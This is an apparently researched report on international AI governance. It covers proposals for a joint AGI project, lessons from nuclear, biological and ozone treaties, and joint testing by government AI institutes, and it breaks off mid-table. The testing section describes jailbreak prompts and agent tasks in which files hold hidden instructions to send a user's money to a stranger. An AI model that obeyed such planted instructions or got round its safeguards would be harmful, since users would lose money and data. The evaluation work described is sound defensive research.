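### One project for the most advanced AI

MAGIC is the strictest of the proposals. No company or country outside it could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. States that signed the treaty would order cloud computing companies to block larger training runs and would restrict chip sales to states that did not sign. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger ones, and if not, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

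All of MAGIC's members would share the benefits, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to begin with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments. Companies could still build narrow systems, for example to detect fraud. But the compute limit would have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The proposal also leaves open how to persuade states to accept the ban, which may be the hardest part.

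Brundage would start with small commitments from companies, without a ban. One company might commit 1% of its compute to the joint project, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have made them. Each step would risk little, so a company could stop if nobody matched it. Brundage puts security first, because pooling several companies' secrets in a badly protected building would let one thief take them all. The members would then work on safety together and agree on how much risk to accept. They would wait until after that to combine their resources and build more capable models than any of them had alone.

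Forethought proposes a joint project with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve another 10% for countries that stopped training frontier models, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. It would hire one or more existing developers to build its models. A country that refused to stop training would lose AI-related trade with the members.

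With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of all votes and the agreement of at least six founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would hold 67%, just over two-thirds. But companies could own shares without voting. If companies bought the whole 23% and the organisers left those shares out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. It would then have two-thirds alone, and only the six-founder rule would restrain it. The treaty would therefore need to fix the US share of votes separately from its share of the money.

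Forethought argues that the United States would have reason to share control because its allies could help pay for the project, supply skilled staff and guarantee deliveries of chips and chipmaking machines. They could also threaten to withhold those supplies. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought accepts that many such threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe that AGI is close. The allies would give up some leverage by joining, since the United States would still control most decisions.

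### Would it end the race?

A new laboratory does not remove existing competitors. In the racing models described earlier, extra teams usually made disaster more likely, and the Human Genome Project sped up when Celera entered. MAGIC avoids this problem by banning competitors, but it requires states that distrust each other to agree, and some way to check that they comply.

Brundage and Forethought instead rely partly on the project having a lead over its rivals. Suppose five developers have 20 units of compute each, and three of them merge into a project with 60. If the project stops adding compute while each rival doubles its own every six months, the rivals catch up in about nine and a half months. The project could use that time to fix a safety problem. Theft of its secrets would shorten that time, and limits on chip sales could lengthen it. If only one of the five developers joined,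 the project would have no lead in compute to use this way.

Building a large lead may also make AI more powerful sooner. Forethought suggests training runs three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. It accepts that this would speed up AI development, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile if the project can then stop and start when it chooses. This is risky because the project would reach dangerous capabilities earlier, and its members would then have to be willing to pause. They might be no more willing than a company if they thought a rival country was close behind.

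Forethought leaves China, the obvious rival, out of the founding group because the United States would probably refuse to include it, and leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. Brundage thinks the project cannot put off the question of China's membership for long. A project limited to the United States and its allies could end the race between companies in those countries while giving China a strong reason to race harder.

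### Who could misuse it, and who could steal from it?

A single project would concentrate power, because whoever controlled it might have a technology that no company, court or government could match. Brundage proposes putting the machines in one organisation but spreading the decisions among many people. He suggests broad approval for the most serious choices and, for some, a group of citizens chosen at random. Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely than a single government to become a dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks.

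Voting rules may not hold once the AI is powerful enough. The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat partly because its technological lead was expected to shrink. An AI project could instead increase the country's lead, and the largest member might then ignore the agreement. Forethought therefore wants every founder to have a switch that can shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. This would make a takeover harder, but a government that controlled the data centres could try to disable the switches first.

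More members also means more people who could leak secrets. A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multinational project could keep its technology from spreading, and thought this might rule the idea out. Supporters reply that one well-guarded project is easier to protect than several companies that are rushing. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep the most sensitive systems off the internet and let each scientist see only part of the work. Brundage is also willing to try dividing up secrets, but warns that too much secrecy would make outsiders distrust the project.

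Forethought would encrypt the model's weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that nobody could unlock them without six founders. That would protect a stored copy well, but to run the model, the project would have to unlock the weights inside a data centre, where a spy or the host government might copy them. Security that good would also need new chips and buildings, so Brundage wants to start on them first.

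### Is CERN the right model?

Particle physicists share CERN because no country wants to build a rival collider and nobody profits from keeping the results secret. AI developers already own the machines they need, and they can sell what they discover or supply it to armies. CERN's rules, which require it to publish its results and exclude military work, would therefore suit a safety laboratory much better than a project to build the most advanced AI.

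Many supporters accept that the comparison is loose. Petropoulos and colleagues take much of their research structure from ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives programme managers unusual freedom to choose and fund projects. In its 2025 report, Forethought does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, and it expects AGI to be more important militarily than satellites were. It also leaves open whether an international AGI project is a good idea. Brundage concedes that his plan resembles the failed Baruch Plan for nuclear energy, but notes that private companies are developing AI, whereas governments developed the atomic bomb.

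One central laboratory could also slow progress on safety. Researchers do not yet know which safety methods will work, and competing groups may try more of them. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Separate teams could disagree and check each other's work, but each extra site would also need protection.

Critics also fear that any treaty would come too late. ITER's members needed 21 years to get from the first summit to a construction agreement. But CERN had its first accelerator running three years after its treaty took effect, and Intelsat's members agreed on interim terms within two years of the American law. Intelsat was quick because the group was small, the United States was in a hurry, and members left the hardest questions for later. An AI project could also start with an interim agreement, but leaving hard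 questions for later would be riskier with AI because the balance of power might shift before the members returned to them.

### What the EU has funded

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a CERN-like institution for AI in 2024. The EU has so far funded a much smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). RAISE is a "virtual institute" that coordinates existing researchers and computers instead of building a new laboratory. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) still described RAISE as a planned "CERN for AI".

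The Commission launched RAISE in November 2025. Its core is €107 million of research grants, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. They include a planned €30 million for AI models in areas such as materials science and climate change. Most of RAISE aims to help scientists in other fields use AI. A smaller part is for research on AI itself, and Ideal-ist's *Apply AI* lists a 2026 funding call, now closed, for projects to advance core AI capabilities.

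The EU has promised larger sums in addition to the pilot grants, but they will mostly buy access to computers and pay for separate projects. BayFOR's *EU launches pilot phase for “RAISE”* reports that the EU will spend €600 million from its research budget to reserve time for scientists at planned "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres. The Commission also plans to double that budget's spending on AI to more than €3 billion a year.

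RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was seeking scientists for its advisory board, with a deadline of 4 September (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). Its future funding is uncertain. The Slovenian government's *AI in Science RAISE 2026*, a set of slides for one of the 2026 calls, answers a question about follow-up money with "Not at present."

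RAISE's €107 million in pilot grants is less than 0.4% of the lowest estimate for the laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues designed. With the €600 million for computing time, the total is about 2%. RAISE may produce useful science with that money, but it was not designed to compete with frontier developers, and its published plans do not require those developers to share their models or slow down.

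## Have international agreements restrained dangerous technologies?

A ban on training advanced AI outside one joint laboratory would work only if states obeyed it even when they could gain by cheating. States have accepted bans or limits on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in 1974 biologists paused some of their own genetic research. These restraints have had widely varying results. Countries have phased out almost all the ozone-destroying chemicals, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than governments once feared. But the Soviet Union secretly built a vast biological weapons programme despite the ban.

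### Why the first nuclear plan failed

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that the US and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could prevent an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for such control between July 1944 and June 1946.

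The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It argued that inspection alone would fail because, if every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out which ones were secretly meant for bombs. The report instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself. Countries could run only safer facilities, such as research reactors. Any national plant for enriching uranium would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

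Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that states ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

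Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviets would have had to open their territory and stop their own programme while the United States still had bombs, and American scientists would have kept their knowledge afterwards. Even a fairer plan might have failed, because Stalin already wanted a bomb and had spies inside the American project.

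### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next attempt left nuclear plants under national control. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody used it for military purposes. At first it inspected only particular plants and materials, often ones that a supplier had exported on condition that they be inspected.

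The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, divided its members into two groups. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they could share in civilian nuclear technology.

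In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Four of these are outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused. West Germany and Japan, for example, had American protection and so less need for bombs. The superpowers also had their own reasons to stop the spread of weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

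The five nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. The world still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the United States and Russia held 90% of them, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May the treaty members' review conference failed for the third time in a row, deadlocked over Iran, as Goodman reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). Six months later, Khotcholava still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses in *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but it has become harder to defend letting only five of its members keep nuclear weapons.

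### How inspectors account for plutonium

The IAEA's accounting and inspection system is known as safeguards. Inspectors check nuclear material much as an auditor checks the stock in a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 107 kg, the 3 kg gap may be due to measurement error or theft. The gap needs investigating if the plant's total measurement error is typically about 1 kg, but means little if that error is typically 3 kg.

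Inspectors also need to know what amount of missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg. Some critics consider that too high, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg.

Inspectors also need to notice a diversion before the state can turn the material into a bomb. The glossary estimates how long the state would take to convert the material into finished metal parts if it had already built and tested everything else it needed.

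| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert | Traditional target for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A well-prepared state with plutonium metal could therefore finish the parts between monthly visits. Large plants are also difficult to check by accounting alone. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1% equals one significant quantity. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras. They watch for tricks listed in the glossary, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

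### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 inspectors at its main nuclear site found the declared material in order. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some at the same site. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let them in. Iraq had also planned to quickly make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, but the war interrupted the work.

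The accounts had been correct but incomplete. The IAEA could legally request special inspections elsewhere, but it did not know where to look. In 1993 it began a programme to fix this, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal secret work.

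The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have it in force, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The five recognised nuclear powers face much lighter checks than other members. They choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and can later withdraw material from inspection, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains.

Better inspection does not guarantee a penalty. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five nuclear powers can veto a penalty there. In the earlier example, deterrence depended on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, and the IAEA can raise only the chance of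 detection.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not set up a body to inspect for violations. A member that suspects another of violating the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused state may have a veto there.

The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention did not cause that decision. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it ran Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed many thousands of people and worked on making diseases such as plague and anthrax more dangerous. Ken Alibek, a senior manager there who later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. Inspections might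 have corrected that mistake, though they might not have changed Soviet policy.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped where the victims had been and found most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992, 20 years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

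Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose the secrets of honest drug companies. Other governments thought that imperfect inspections would still deter some cheating. Inspection is technically difficult because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a tiny sample can multiply into a large stock within days. Inspectors therefore cannot use a threshold quantity for bacteria as they do for plutonium, where the threshold is 8 kg.

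### How the ozone treaty worked

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998 and gave poorer countries ten more years. In 1990 the members decided to phase CFCs out completely.

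Governments could count these chemicals in tonnes. The treaty defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 1,000 tonnes, imported 200 and exported 300 had consumed 900. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If all 300 tonnes of exports had gone to non-members, the country's consumption would have been counted as 1,200 tonnes.

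Within a year of the Montreal Protocol taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and the treaty provided for later bans on products that contained them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Control of trade with non-Parties* sets out an exemption for non-members that could prove they were meeting the same limits. The trade rules encouraged countries to join and discouraged companies from moving production abroad. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

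A fund set up in 1990 pays the extra costs that poorer countries incur by complying. In November 2026 the members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets, the Ozone Secretariat reports. Since 1992 a committee has examined countries that miss their targets and recommended ways for them to return to compliance.

Expert panels for the Montreal Protocol review the science and the available substitutes. As members learn more, they can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty without a new round of ratification. Hundreds of scientists contributed to the latest review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The treaty has 198 members (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025), which is every eligible party.

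Self-interest made this easier. A 1988 US government estimate put the long-run cost of the cuts to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefits at more than $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted regulation but expected to sell the replacements. The treaty also helped create those replacements, because firms could invest in them knowing there would be demand.

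Members of the Montreal Protocol have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, though NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of cold winds. Before the latest research, scientists expected the Antarctic layer to recover by about 2066.

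Scientists can also check countries' reports by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. The parties' own reviews then found weaknesses in the treaty's institutions, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

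Some of those weaknesses remain. Emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that the treaty has covered since 2019, are roughly 10,000 to 13,000 tonnes higher than countries' reports can explain. At their 2026 meeting, the members could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The treaty also exempts chemicals used to make other chemicals, on the assumption that little would escape. Their use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) estimates that the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

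### The pause that scientists kept

In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter about a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment, which might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or spread genes from cancer-causing viruses. The following February, about 140 scientists from more than a dozen countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold.

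There are no known violations of the pause. It was easy to keep because it lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and affected few laboratories. Most of the scientists knew each other and worked to publish, so anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble using the results openly. Few companies had money at stake yet, and the scientists feared that legislators would impose something stricter if the scientists didn't act themselves.

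In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health replaced the informal agreement with rules for the research it funded, and an institution that broke them could lose its grants. The rules did not bind private companies, though many followed them voluntarily. Competition between laboratories to produce human insulin with bacteria soon put the rules under more strain. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA before it was officially approved. They destroyed the material and repeated the work, but the breach became public and led to questions in the Senate.

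The government relaxed the rules from 1978 as evidence grew that most experiments were safe. Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work briefly while they work out precautions. It is weaker evidence that they would pause for years, or while rivals stood to make billions. It also had no effect on Biopreparat, which was applying the same new genetic methods to weapons.

### What separated success from failure

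Five conditions help to explain the different results.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol | Asilomar pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Countable input** | Yes: plutonium and enriched uranium | No: microbes multiply | Yes: tonnes of chemicals | No, but scientists published their work |
| **Substitutes** | Partial: allies' protection and civilian nuclear power | Partial: other weapons | Good for most uses | Safer experiments |
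| **Few suppliers** | Yes, for the hardest technology | No | Yes | Few laboratories had the skills |
| **Penalties for outsiders** | Export limits, applied unevenly | None | Trade bans | Loss of grants, but only from 1976 |
| **Great-power interest** | Strong in stopping the spread, weak in disarming | Weak on the Soviet side | Strong | Little at stake |

Four cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The Montreal Protocol met all five. The nuclear treaty had powerful supporters and covered an input that could be counted, but export limits depended on politics. In 2008, for example, the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their usual rules, although India had stayed outside the treaty and tested nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked most of the conditions, and the Soviet Union was able to violate it for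 two decades with few consequences.

Cheating on an agreement is easier to detect when a technology's inputs can be counted and come from few suppliers, and less rewarding when substitutes exist and countries outside the agreement face penalties. The interests of the great powers affect whether states agree to measures of either kind. That may be why the Baruch Plan failed even though uranium was countable and its proposed Authority would have controlled the supply.

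### Which nuclear comparisons hold for AI?

Like nuclear technology, AI has civilian and military uses, great strategic value and, in the view of many researchers, the potential for catastrophe. Hatz finds the closest practical parallel in inputs. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, which are physical objects, so governments could limit access to them somewhat as they limit access to enriched uranium. But chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect. They also have many harmless uses, and there is no equivalent of the 8 kg threshold for the amount of compute that makes a model dangerous.

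The comparison fails more seriously once a developer has trained a model. A thief who copies the model's weights leaves the original file in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it can when someone takes plutonium from a plant. Limits on chips would only slow the thief down, because running a model takes much less compute than training it.

Hatz lists other differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled the first nuclear programmes. AI also changes faster, and governments disagree more about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Private control and rapid change matter less if the model is the Montreal Protocol, which regulated private companies and let members tighten its limits as the science improved. But CFCs had only a few uses, and substitutes existed for those. AI is a general-purpose technology,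 and a country that gave up its most capable models might find no substitute.

Many of the works in Hatz's review therefore reject copying the IAEA directly for AI and prefer to combine features of several institutions. Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid plans that have already failed and makes bold proposals easier to discuss, even if AI is not very similar to nuclear technology. The review is less useful for judging whether the nuclear comparison is the best one, because it includes only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

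Familiarity may also explain some of the nuclear analogy's popularity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies mainly on nuclear arms control, partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence, though it acknowledges that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly. Shared intuitions are a good reason to use the comparison to explain a problem, but they do not show that the same solution would work.

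A shock can make governments consider proposals they would normally dismiss. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the atomic bomb had this effect between 1944 and 1951, and a serious AI accident might do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union still failed to agree in those years, because each thought it would be safer with its own bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues expect a similar obstacle for AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

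## What have government AI institutes and joint scientific reports produced?

Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to develop a way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. No agreed method exists yet, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium. The institutes have made progress on common tests, but most can examine a new model only if its developer agrees. Their joint tests are not known to have delayed any release.

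### How an institute gets to test a model

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the federal standards agency NIST. Their staff give a model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how often it succeeds. They also try to get around its safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported in January 2026 that the UK institute's tests had included 1.8 million attempts to misuse 22 unnamed models, and that every model had failed to block some of them.

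Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI can also test models in classified settings with specialists from other agencies, which a private evaluator would find hard to match.

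The public sees little of this work. Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations from the UK institute, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK and US institutes carried out both evaluations together in late 2024.

### An international network without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding mission statement (2024) committed the members to advancing AI safety and helping governments and the public understand the risks.

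The United States helped lead the Network's first joint test. Its institute did not take part in the next two, although one of them used software the institute had written. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the institute's renaming in 2025 as a pivot away from "safety".

The Network also dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name fits the joint tests well, as they were mostly about how to measure. The change may also have made it easier for the United States to stay in the Network,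 which still listed it as a member in July 2026.

China has never belonged to the Network, so the members are agreeing on methods without the United States' main rival in AI. Members can still test many Chinese models, because the developers let anyone download them. The AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But these tests begin only after a model is public, and by then nobody can recall it.

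### Three institutes, one model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test, on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had made freely available. They chose easy tests to see whether three laboratories would get the same result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores.

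| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| **School maths problems (% correct)** | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| **Reading comprehension (F1 score)** | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| **Instructions for the reading test** | Basic, with four worked examples | Basic, no examples | Detailed, asking the model to reason step by step |

In the maths test, a program picks the final answer out of the model's working. It can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format, and a length limit can cut the working short. The institutes compared their code and records, found that they had handled answer formats and length limits differently, and fixed the problem. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points.

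The reading scores differed for another reason. Neither team had made a mistake, but the US team scored 9.4 points higher than the UK team because it had spent longer improving its instructions. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes). If the right answer has two words and the model gives four, including those two, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%.

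The ± figures show only the uncertainty from chance, which was less than half a point in the reading test. The choice of method affected the score more than 20 times as much. If an agreement required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more, this model would need them based on the US institute's score but not on the other two. The institutes' remedy was to report the range of scores that different methods produce.

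### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, which Singapore led. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

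Human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to jailbreak attempts only about half the time.

The institutes also had a third AI model grade the answers, since human reviewers are slow and expensive. Its grades differed from the human reviewers' grades on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Most often, the AI grader accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model being tested explained what kind of sample would work and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

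Translation also caused problems. Canada's reviewers found that a prompt meant to test copyright violation no longer did so, because the poem, T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was already out of copyright there. The institutes also ran most tests only once and had few reviewers per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

### When a faulty test makes an agent look safe

The Network published its third and largest exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one half of the exercise tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly fraudulent, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of posts to publish that included a password.

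The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to finish it. In Farsi, however, lack of skill made the agents look safer, because they often started harmful tasks but could not complete them. Canada's institute therefore expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they improve. AI judges were less reliable when assessing agents than when assessing conversations, and disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language.

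In the other half, the UK, EU and Australian institutes gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They varied the settings one at a time to see which affected the score. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), led to almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered one model's score but not the other's.

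Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. They occurred in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, although a more capable agent could usually have worked around them. One puzzle misnamed a file, causing four of ten attempts to fail. A tester who overlooked such faults could underestimate a model's hacking ability.

The institutes concluded that testers should try different settings on a few tasks first, set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and check that every task can be solved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up with a joint test of how agents leak data in everyday use, when nobody is attacking them.

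### Shared methods, but few known changes to models

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight principles that the members agree on. Several address problems that the joint tests exposed. Evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, read the model's transcripts for faults and state how uncertain the result is.

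In July 2026 the Network completed its first guide to good practice, intended for third-party evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's best performance and keep records. The members plan further guidance on agents. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about the UK and US institutes testing models differently. A common guide could reduce that problem, though no member has to follow it.

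There is no public record of a developer changing a model or a release because of the Network's joint tests. This is unsurprising, because the institutes were testing their own methods on models that were already available. In the language and agent exercises, they also did not reveal which model got which score, so customers could not put pressure on developers whose models scored poorly.

Institutes have had more effect when they worked directly with one company. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that work with the UK and US institutes had led it to strengthen its safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts, and a company can choose which findings to mention.

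### Two reports on the science

Governments have also asked scientists to summarise what is known about AI. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many co-authors wrote one summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued the other, its *Preliminary Report* (2026).

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
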